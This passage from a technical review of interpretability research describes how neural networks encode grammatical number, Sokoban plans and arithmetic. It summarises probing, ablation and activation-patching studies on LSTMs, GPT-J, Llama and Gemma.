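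Ten units in the second layer behave this way. Setting all ten to zero reduced accuracy on easy sentences more than setting random groups of ten to zero did.

### A sentence in which the two codes disagree

In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the two kinds of unit hold the following values.

| After | Long-range units | Short-range units |
|---|---|---|
| The boy | Singular | Singular |
| near the | Singular | Singular |
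| cars | Singular | Plural |
| greets | Ready for a new subject | Singular |

The sentence itself thus has the same effect as a mismatched edit just before the verb. Both kinds of unit feed into the output layer, where their connections favour singular or plural verb forms. In a simplified version, let L and S be the long-range and short-range values, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural. The output layer computes aL + bS, and a positive result favours "greets". Here L = 1 and S = −1, so the network favours the correct form only if a is larger than b.

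The accuracies in the first table suggest that the output layer uses both the long-range and short-range codes. With a plural subject, changing the second noun from "cars" to "car" lowers the intact network's accuracy by 7 points. When the plural unit is set to zero, the same change lowers accuracy by about 30 points. This larger drop is consistent with the short-range code having more influence when the long-range code is missing.

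The network still gets about half of the sentences with two different nouns right, so the simplified version is too simple. If L were zero, the network would always follow the second noun and get all of these sentences wrong. The short-range signal may be weak by the time the verb arrives, or the remaining long-range unit may help, since an inactive plural unit is also a sign that the subject is singular.

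It is debatable whether these are two encodings of one variable. The long-range units encode the number of the subject, and the short-range units encode the number of the latest noun or verb. These are the same in "The boy greets" but differ at "cars" in "The boy near the cars greets". The network also does not seem to convert one encoding into the other, since it sets both when it reads the subject.

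Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units nearly always held the correct grammatical number, even when the network predicted the wrong verb form. They suspected that the short-range units interfered but did not test this. An experiment could set one kind of unit to singular and the other to plural in the same sentence, then vary the strength of each to measure how much weight the output layer gives them.

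### What resets the long-range units

When the network reads the subject, the long-range unit that matches the subject's number opens its input gate and stores that number. The input gate then almost closes, and the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. The network also needs a signal for when the subject's number is no longer needed.

Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure and found one whose activity stays positive from the subject to its verb, even when another noun and verb come in between, and then drops sharply. This unit has unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both long-range units and strong negative connections to their input gates. While its activity is positive, the long-range units keep the number they have stored and block new ones. When its activity turns negative after the verb, the effect reverses and they can store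 a new number.

The evidence for this account comes mostly from the connections and the timing. Lakretz and colleagues set a group of structure-tracking units to zero, which reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, but they did not report the effect of zeroing this unit alone.

The account predicts that a network with so few long-range units can't store the grammatical number of two subjects at once, as it must in "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The long-range units are still storing the number of "boy" when "farmer" appears, so only the short-range units can store the number of "farmer", and "fathers" overwrites it before "watches".

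Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, confirmed this in an LSTM trained on Italian. On the inner verb of such sentences, the network made systematic errors and scored below chance, while human readers stayed above chance. Below-chance accuracy suggests that the network is using the number of another noun, which could be either the latest noun or the outer subject, whose number the long-range units hold.

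The same study found long-range units in 19 of 20 networks trained on Italian that differed only in their random starting weights. In seven of the 19, a single unit encodes both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. The other 12 have units that respond to only one number, as in the English network. The task and the architecture therefore do not determine the format.

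### Probes trained at one word and tested at another

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already found signs of a changing format in the same English network. They used sentences with five words between the subject and the verb, where the third of those words was a noun of the opposite grammatical number. They trained a separate probe on the memory cell at each word and tested each probe at all the other words.

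When the network chose the right verb, probes trained on any of the five words between the subject and the verb worked about equally well on the other four. Probes trained at the subject or at the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network has a short-term "surface" format around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" one.

However, the long-range units may keep the same format throughout. A probe trained at the subject can use many units that respond to the current word. Later words overwrite the activity of these units, so a probe trained at a later word has to rely on units that keep the subject's number. In the 2019 study by Lakretz and colleagues, probes on the individual long-range units kept working across the whole gap. The poor transfer could therefore come from changes in other units while the long-range encoding stays stable.

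Giulianelli and colleagues also used probes to edit the network's activations. Just after the subject, they shifted the activations slightly to bring the probe's prediction closer to the correct grammatical number, then ran the network on the rest of the sentence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", and the edit made "suggests" clearly more likely.

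Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on versions in which the words were randomly replaced by others of the same grammatical type. There were only 41 natural sentences, and the edit corrected a net three of them. The second gain was 18 sentences out of 369.

The edit changed the hidden state and the memory cell in both layers, so it probably affected both kinds of number unit. It shows that the network uses the information the probes detect, but not which encoding the output depended on. The edit always pushed towards the correct number, so it did not test whether pushing towards the wrong number would produce the wrong verb.

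### Subject number in transformers

These results describe LSTMs, which transformers have since replaced as language models. In a transformer, an attention head near the verb can attend to the subject, but some models still process short- and long-range agreement differently. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) reports two agreement mechanisms in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet uses one mechanism for all sentences.

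Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how the small model Pythia-70m uses a subject's grammatical number to choose the verb. If the verb comes right after its subject, no attention head needs to move the number. Otherwise, attention copies the number from the subject to the last word before the verb, either directly or through the word after the subject. Along the way, the network converts features for plural nouns into features that affect the choice of verb.

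This conversion produces encodings that are separate enough to erase one at a time. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) studied BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. BERT encodes number along different directions in nouns and in the missing verb, and erasing either set of directions had no effect when applied to the other kind of word. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that BERT's choice of verb form depends on a linear encoding of the subject's number. This encoding is at the subject in the first layer and at the verb in the last. In the middle layers it is spread over several words, especially when other words also indicate the subject's number.

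The transfer can depend largely on a single dimension of one attention head's output, as Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in the larger model Pythia-1b in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. Swapping that dimension between a singular and a plural sentence had about 71% of the effect of changing the subject itself, while swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost none. A second head carries a weaker signal, so the model has a partial backup.

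Many of these models also mark only the plural and treat the singular as the default. Solinsky and Pakhomov found this pattern in Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, with few exceptions. In Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, removing a plural feature from a plural noun usually affected the verb more than adding it to a singular noun.

### Near and later moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone. The network runs its three LSTM layers three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each with one number for every square of the board.

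Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found 59 "path channels" that encode planned moves. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a strong activation on a square means the agent plans to push a box right from there. Other channels encode the agent's own movements in the same way or combine several directions.

The network uses separate channels for near and later moves. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels are better at predicting moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

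The separation is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, so only the strongest stays active. This lets the network settle on one move, but it would also erase any plan for a different move there later. The long-term channels do not take part in this competition and can hold the second move until the first is over.

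### How a later move becomes the next one

Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square now and another box down from it later. The short-term channel for "right" and the long-term channel for "down" are both active at that square. The long-term channel already sends a signal to the short-term channel for "down", but the active "right" channel keeps one of the short-term "down" channel's gates nearly shut.

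In a simplified example with invented numbers, which ignores the cell's old contents, the short-term "down" activation is o × tanh(i × j), where j is the blocked gate. If o = 0.8, i = 1 and j = 0.05, the activation is 0.04. After the agent makes the first push, the network receives the new positions as input and clears "right" from the square. If j then rises to 0.9, the activation rises to 0.57, and "down" becomes the short-term plan.

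This converts one encoding into another, which nothing in the LSTM language model does. In this example, the two channels at first hold different variables, since one holds the first push from the square and the other holds the second. At other times they overlap, as when one long-term channel for upward pushes stays active after the short-term channels become active, so the network holds the same planned push in two places.

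The two kinds of channel also feed partly different parts of the network, and the long-term channels feed the short-term ones. The network copies planned pushes from the box channels to the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. Other channels then pick out the agent's next move and pass it to the output. At least one of these also receives a negative signal from a long-term channel, which removes moves that are still far off. The same encoding can therefore promote a move in one channel and suppress it in another.

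### Causal tests on the plan

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values those channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the information still available. This reduced the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

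They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move.

| What they edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, last stage | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, first stage | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels | 88.1% |
| Box channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent channels only | 53.2% |
| Directions from a box probe | 82.5% |
| Directions from an agent probe | 20.7% |

The score for agent channels is low partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one. The probes did worse than the channels they were meant to detect. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

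One experiment tested the short-term channels, which hold near plans, separately from the long-term channels, which hold later ones. When a path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative value there, which spreads back along the path and erases it. Making that value positive preserved the neighbouring part of the path in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term channels. The difference makes sense if competition between directions also erases moves from the short-term channels.

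Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed both kinds of channel. An automatic labelling method found 2 to 5 long-term channels and 26 to 31 short-term channels in each network.

The evidence for the transfer from long-term to short-term channels is less direct. Taufeeque and colleagues measured what each channel contributes to the gates before and after the first push, but they report no experiment that edits this step. One could test it by changing only the long-term channel from "down" to "left" while the first push is still pending. If the short-term channel switched to "left" after the push and the agent moved the second box left, this would show that the later move comes from the long-term encoding. If the agent still pushed the box down, the network must have stored the plan elsewhere or worked it out again from the board.

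## Numbers in language models: approximate size and exact digits

Language models encode a number's approximate size separately from its remainders after division by 2, 5 or 10. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit. Together, the approximate size and a remainder can determine the exact number, though neither is enough alone.

### Two partial answers to one sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues traced this circuit, and *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes it as combining estimates of magnitude with lookup tables for memorised facts.

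For 36 + 59, the last-digit path needs only the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Suppose the other path estimates the sum at about 92. The nearest number ending in 5 is 95, so that is the answer. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would give the same answer. Neither path has to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the estimate already covers the whole sum.

Errors in the two paths should also have different effects. If the estimate were 101, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, which is off by ten but has the right last digit. If the last-digit path produced a 6, the answer would be 96, which is off by only one.

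### Slow and fast waves

Researchers often describe both kinds of information as waves, or Fourier features. For a period T, a number n corresponds to the point (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)) on a circle that takes T steps to go round. Numbers with the same remainder after division by T share a point, so a circle with a short period encodes a remainder. A circle with a long period places nearby numbers close together, so it encodes rough size.

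Zhou, Fu and colleagues (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024) trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, further on sums of numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of new questions correctly. When they applied the model's final output step to layers 20 to 30, the top prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers made it exact.

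They then split each component's effect on the scores of the possible answers into waves. For "Put together 15 and 93", for example, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of even numbers. The table shows how four waves of equal strength, all peaking at 108, would score some of the possible answers.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
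| 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.9999 | 1.12 |
| 110 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.9997 | 1.50 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 3.99 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 3.82 |

The slow wave barely changes between 108 and 109, and the fast waves have the same values at 108 and 118. If all the waves are weighted equally, the numbers most easily confused with the right answer are those ten away, so a little noise is more likely to cause an error of ten than an error of one.

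To find out which components supply which waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones, with the boundary at a period of about 10.4. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Filtered components | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs mainly supply the size and attention mainly supplies the remainders, but the MLPs evidently supply some remainders too. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs alone lowers performance by less than two points, yet removing them from both the MLPs and attention does far more damage than removing them from attention alone. The MLPs' remainders therefore seem to partly make up for the loss when attention's are missing.

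The errors are what we would expect if the model used two separate paths. Without low-frequency waves in the MLPs, the model tends to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still gets the last digit right. It misses by less than 6 when attention lacks high-frequency waves.

A network can also add without the fast waves, though less accurately. GPT-2-XL, trained only on sums, had no strong fast waves but reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% with the same training, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it the number embeddings (the vectors that represent number tokens at the network's input) of a model trained on text. Those embeddings already contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

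### Numbers on a helix

The filters act on the scores of possible answers, so they do not directly show how a model stores the numbers it has to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a formula to the activations at the number tokens themselves, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

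The list has nine terms: the number a, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C gives each term a direction in the residual stream. A straight line combined with one circle makes an ordinary helix, and this formula combines the line with four circles.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses a helix to add numbers. They ran the model on a sum, replaced the activations at the first number with the helix's fitted values for another number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the other number's real activations. It rose by 6.13 with the nine directions that best capture the variation in the activations, and by 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the result is not just due to the formula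 being flexible enough to fit anything.

Dropping the linear term reduced the effect only slightly, to 6.83. Most of the information about size therefore seems to come from the circle with period 100. This circle goes round once between 0 and 99, so for two-digit numbers it gives both the rough size and the remainder after division by 100. Size and remainder are stored here in the same kind of format, as circles with longer or shorter periods.

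The helix only partly describes how GPT-J stores numbers. When the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, the nine best directions restored more of the model's behaviour than the helix did.

A model can add numbers on a circle by adding their angles. With period 10, each unit is 36°, so the number 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. Their sum is 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. With period 100, each unit is 3.6°, and the angles 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. An error of 4° shifts the period-100 result by about one but is far too small to change the last digit given by the period-10 result.

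In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix for the sum had less effect on the output in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Llama may use other methods as well.

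In GPT-J, the MLPs handle both size and remainders, while attention mostly moves the inputs. GPT-J and GPT-2-XL both combine slow and fast waves, but they divide the work between MLPs and attention differently, so the split in GPT-2-XL is not a general rule.

Size alone would not be precise enough for exact sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, with an R² of 0.997, and then added positions along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

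When GPT-J gives a wrong number for a sum, it is ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. The low answers were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, which counts against a failure to carry as the cause. The scores of possible answers usually have a strong wave with period 10, which raises the scores of the numbers ten above and below the correct one. The fault therefore more likely lies in how later layers turn the helix into an answer.

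### Digits or waves

A model could instead store each decimal digit separately. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a probe for each digit that maps the activations to a point on a circle with ten positions. For numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was 20% or less. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

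These results do not clearly distinguish a digit encoding from a wave encoding. For the last digit, the two are identical. For the tens digit, they differ in principle, because a digit circle puts all the numbers from 40 to 49 at 144°, while a circle with period 100 spreads them from 144° to 176.4°. But a probe can rotate the second circle back by 16.2°, which puts all ten numbers within 16.2° of the correct position, and the boundary with the next digit is 18° away. The probe could therefore read every tens digit from a clean circle with period 100, although it would have little room for noise.

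Levy and Geva also edited the digits. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. A successful edit of the tens digit would change the answer to 325. The edits produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a number close to it in about half. Editing along a single direction for the number's value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva acknowledge that a second encoding could explain the low rate of exact success. Alternatively, the information may have already moved to other tokens. The results also do not show whether the model uses digits or waves, since a half turn on the circle with period 100 would also change 375 to 325.

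The waves at least match the embeddings well. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe around waves and tested it on numbers it had not seen in training. The probe recovered the exact value almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, and did better than a similar probe built around binary digits.

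The few numbers that the probe misread in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999) seem to cause some of the model's arithmetic errors. Adjusting their embeddings to fit the common pattern reduced the error rate on sums involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. But OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly follow the pattern, gets only 0.05% of sums wrong. Accurate addition therefore doesn't require embeddings of this form, though later layers could still create the waves.

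### Waves that no linear reader can use

Embeddings can contain a periodic pattern without encoding a remainder in a usable form. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

Researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether linear probes could read a number's remainder after division from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes on a transformer's embeddings scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. Probes on an LSTM's embeddings scored about 0 for both, although the wave with period 10 in those embeddings was stronger than in the transformer's.

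Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe can succeed only if there is a peak, but that a peak does not guarantee success. A peak shows that numbers with different remainders have different average positions, but a probe can tell them apart only if the groups also don't overlap. For example, if a network placed each two-digit number on a line at the sum of its digits, the average position would rise steadily with the last digit, producing a peak at period 10. But 12, 21 and 30 would all be at position 3, so no probe could recover the last digit.

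The periods seem to come from the way people write numbers. In transformers that learned to add long numbers in base 10, probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. The factors of the base explain this, because in base 10 the remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine the last digit. Sixteen has no such pair of factors, and probes did no better than chance in base 16.

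### Months, hours and the same 28 neurons

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not add the months on a circle with period 12, as one might expect given that months repeat every 12 steps.

Distributed alignment search identified the subspaces that hold the sum. Copying the activations in these subspaces from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Copying them from a month question into an addition prompt made the model give the month question's sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never made it name a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. When the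 model named the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum, so some of its errors occur in converting the sum to a month.

Some answers were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Sums of months never reach 100, so the model doesn't need to encode the hundreds digit when it adds them. The activations from these sums therefore determine the last two digits of the answer to the addition prompt, but leave two possible sizes.

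Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons of a single MLP, about 0.2% of that layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to directions perpendicular to those of the other groups.

Two of the neurons encode whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. This is direct evidence that a model can lose a remainder while keeping the rest of the number. Using the circles to steer the model towards a chosen answer was harder and required making them ten times their normal size, so later layers may rely on other information as well.

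When Todd and colleagues trained a model further on sums of months, its circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 became sharper, but those with other periods did not.

### Errors in multiplication

In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. It got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one, compared with 44.4% expected by chance.

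This suggests that the model can lose the exact digit but still keep track of whether it is odd or even. A wave with period 2 over the whole product would not fully explain this, because it determines only whether the last digit is odd or even. To preserve whether the tens digit is odd or even, a model needs a wave with period 20 or a separate encoding for each digit. Separate encodings are plausible here, since Qwen models write one digit per token and compute the tens digit as a separate answer.

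The pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, even though that model was slightly more accurate overall. It did not appear in Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma-4-E2B, which solved fewer than 30% of the problems and may often have been guessing. In the highest columns of Qwen3.5-2B's answers, most wrong digits were off by one, which Bolton and colleagues attribute to errors in carrying. They did not examine the models' activations, so the link to separate encodings is an inference from the errors.

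### Strings and quantities

The same digits can stand for a quantity or for a string of characters, as in a telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the numerical distance on a logarithmic scale and with the edit distance, which is the number of characters one must change to turn one string into the other. The numbers 100 and 200 are close in edit distance because they differ in only one character.

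They also repeated the question with the numbers inside "int()" or "str()", which programmers use to mark integers and strings. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each measure explains, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | Numerical distance | Edit distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int() | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| str() | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

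Context changes the relative strength of the two influences but removes neither, and this can lead to bad decisions. In one task, the models had to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791 parts per million of a compound when the target was 785. Across many such choices, Llama-3.1-8B picked the option with more matching digits instead of the closer one 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47% and 0.4%.

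Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B could partly recover both numerical distance and edit distance from the activations just before the model's rating. The probe for numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance. The probe for edit distance was less specific, correlating at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

This does not show that the model stores each number twice. The probes recover distances between two numbers, which the model could compute from a single encoding. If it stored 785 and 685 digit by digit, for example, one part of the model could count the matching digits and another could compare the hundreds. The ratings and the choice of test tube show only that the model makes both comparisons.

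### One encoding with parts, or several encodings

The rough size and the last digit can be seen as parts of a single encoding because neither identifies the number by itself. A last digit of 5 fits both 95 and 105, and a rough size of 92 fits several numbers. Similarly, the written number 95 is one encoding of ninety-five, even though it has two digits. The model also combines the parts in its output, where the waves add up to a single score for each answer.

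The argument for treating these as several encodings is that models compute and use the parts separately. In Llama, different neurons write the circles for different periods. In GPT-J, later neurons that respond mainly to one period of the sum often raise and lower answer scores in a pattern with the same period. Filtering out slow waves causes different errors from filtering out fast ones, and silencing the two neurons for odd and even sums also produces different errors.

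Each argument is right, but about a different variable. A number's rough size and its last digit are both distinct from the number itself, since each can stay the same while the number changes. The model encodes them separately, and the two encodings together make up one encoding of the number. We would expect different components to read each part, and each part to fail separately, so neither result shows that the model stores the number twice.

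Whether a sum is odd or even is a better candidate for one variable in two encodings. In Llama, the two neurons supply a direction for it. The circle with period 10 also determines parity, but a linear probe cannot read it from the circle because odd and even digits alternate around it. Silencing the two neurons makes the answers less certain even though the circle remains, so later layers must also use the direction.

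A further test could edit the direction to "odd" but leave the circle at an even digit. If later layers simply add the two contributions, the scores of the neighbouring odd numbers should rise. If some neurons still respond as though the sum were even, they probably use the circle rather than the direction.

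## One arithmetic answer held for the current digit and for the next

Many language models write numbers one digit at a time. To answer 17 + 35, such a model writes 5 and then 2, but to choose the 5 it must work out that 7 + 5 carries into the tens. It may therefore hold information about the second digit when it writes the first. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images. They found one set of directions that controls the digit the model is about to write and another that mainly affects the digit after it.

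### The subspace that controls the answer

Gemma has 48 layers and a residual stream of 3,840 dimensions. The researchers told it to output only a number and turned off its reasoning mode, so it could not write down intermediate steps. They used all 5,050 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 whose sum is at most 99, and all 5,050 subtractions of two such numbers whose result is not negative. Each problem appeared once as text and once as an image, so the two operations and two formats gave four conditions. The comparisons between text and images use only problems that the model answered correctly in both formats.

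For each condition, distributed alignment search learned a subspace at layer 43, at the last token before the answer. If the base problem's answer is 31 and the source problem's is 52, swapping the source's activations in this subspace into the base problem should make the model write 52. The subspace has 22 dimensions, the smallest of the three sizes tested that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32 dimensions in every condition. The swap produced the source's complete answer in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases, depending on the condition.

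### Directions that the output layer can and cannot read

The output layer gives each digit a score by multiplying the final activations h by a vector for that digit. To choose between 5 and 3, only the difference between their scores matters:

score(5) − score(3) = h · (w₅ − w₃).

The differences between the ten digit vectors span nine dimensions. A change in h that is perpendicular to all nine does not affect which digit scores highest.

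Juan and colleagues split the 22-dimensional subspace by its overlap with the digit differences. Nine directions contain all of the overlap and form the readout part. The other 13 are perpendicular to the digit differences and form the reserve part. Because they make the split at layer 43, later layers could still convert a change in the reserve part into a change in the digit scores.

They do so only to a small extent for the current digit. The model wrote the source's first digit 94.7% of the time when the researchers edited only the readout part, and 14.0% of the time when they edited only the reserve part.

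The readout part is also necessary for the full swap. When the researchers removed the nine digit dimensions from the subspace, the success rate fell from 70–87% to less than 1%. Removing nine random dimensions instead left it at 34–79%.

### A mismatched edit with 52 and 57

To find out what the reserve part does, the researchers made the two parts encode different numbers. Suppose the original problem is 17 + 14 = 31. They would replace the readout part with that of a problem whose answer is 52, and the reserve part with that of a problem whose answer is 57. Both answers begin with 5, so they differ only in the second digit.

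The model wrote the reserve part's number (57 in this example) in 69.2% of cases and the readout part's number (52) in 3.7%. When both parts came from 52, it wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases. The edit hardly affected the first digit, whose average probability was 0.965 with the mismatch and 0.963 without it.

As a control, the researchers took the reserve part from an unrelated number. The model then wrote 57 in only 8.9% of cases, so the effect depends on which number the reserve part comes from. A rate near 10% is unsurprising, since some unrelated numbers also end in 7.

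### How the second digit reaches the output

After writing 5, the model processes it as a new token. Attention heads at this token can read the key-value cache, which holds the keys and values that each layer stored for earlier tokens. The edit came after layer 43, so it could change only what later layers stored.

In a separate set of trials, the researchers made the same edits but supplied the 5 themselves, and changed nothing else. The table shows the average probability of each second digit, using 52 and 57 as the example.

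| Readout part from | Reserve part from | Next digit is 2 | Next digit is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 0.824 | 0.010 |
| 52 | 57 | 0.040 | 0.737 |
| 52 | Original problem | 0.132 | 0.087 |

With the mismatched edit, the model's top prediction was the reserve part's digit in 77.6% of cases. When the reserve part came from another number with the same first digit, the probability of the 7 was only 0.020.

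The researchers also traced where the information becomes readable by the output layer. At the second step, they measured how the mismatch changed the activations along the nine digit dimensions and compared that change with the difference between ordinary runs whose answers were 57 and 52. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.11 at layer 44, jumped to 0.72 at layer 45, and reached a median of 0.85 in the final layer.

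As in the other networks, this is a conversion between formats. Attention at the second digit reads the cached information, and the model turns it into a format the output layer can use. Juan and colleagues did not identify which attention heads are responsible.

### Numbers that differ in both digits

If the readout part sets the current digit and the reserve part sets the next one, combining the readout part of 52 with the reserve part of 67 should produce 57. The table shows how often each edit produced 52, the hybrid 57 or the original answer. As before, these numbers are examples that represent many similar cases.

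| Readout part from | Reserve part from | 52 | 57 | Original answer, 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 74.5% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| 52 | 67 | 4.7% | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 52 | Original problem | 10.4% | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Original problem | 52 | 4.4% | 1.2% | 75.9% |

The mismatched edit produced the hybrid in 51.6% of cases, about two-thirds as often as the matched edit produced the number 52. Most failures were in the second digit, which followed the reserve part in 57.7% of cases, while the first digit followed the readout part in 83.9%. When the reserve part came from an unrelated number, the edit produced a hybrid ending in that number's last digit in 49.1% of cases.

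In the last row, the model had the readout part of 31 and the reserve part of 52. On the simplest account, it should have written 32, but it wrote the original answer more than three-quarters of the time, so changing the reserve part alone usually doesn't change the second digit.

One possible explanation is that the model can also recover the second digit from elsewhere. The edit leaves the original problem in the prompt, along with everything that the first 43 layers stored. This information points to 31, which is consistent with a first digit of 3 but not with a first digit of 5, so the reserve part may have more influence when the model writes 5. One could test this by replacing only the reserve part of a 31 with that of a 37, since both numbers start with 3. If the model still wrote 31, the second digit would probably have another source.

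### Text and images

Each condition has its own 22-dimensional subspace. Juan and colleagues tested whether text and images use the same directions by using the subspace from one condition to swap activations in another. They scored the result on a scale where 0% is the effect of a random subspace and 100% is the effect of the condition's own subspace.

The average score was 77.3% when only the operation changed, and 53.2% between text and images with the same operation. The subspaces therefore overlap but are not the same.

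The researchers then fitted one rotation and one scale factor for each pair of conditions to convert a change of answer in one subspace, such as from 31 to 52, into the corresponding change in the other. On problems left out of the fitting, the score for text and images rose to 91.4%. Rotation alone gave 71.8%, and an unrestricted linear map gave 96.3%. The unrestricted map can also stretch some directions more than others, so its small advantage suggests the two arrangements of numbers have nearly the same shape.

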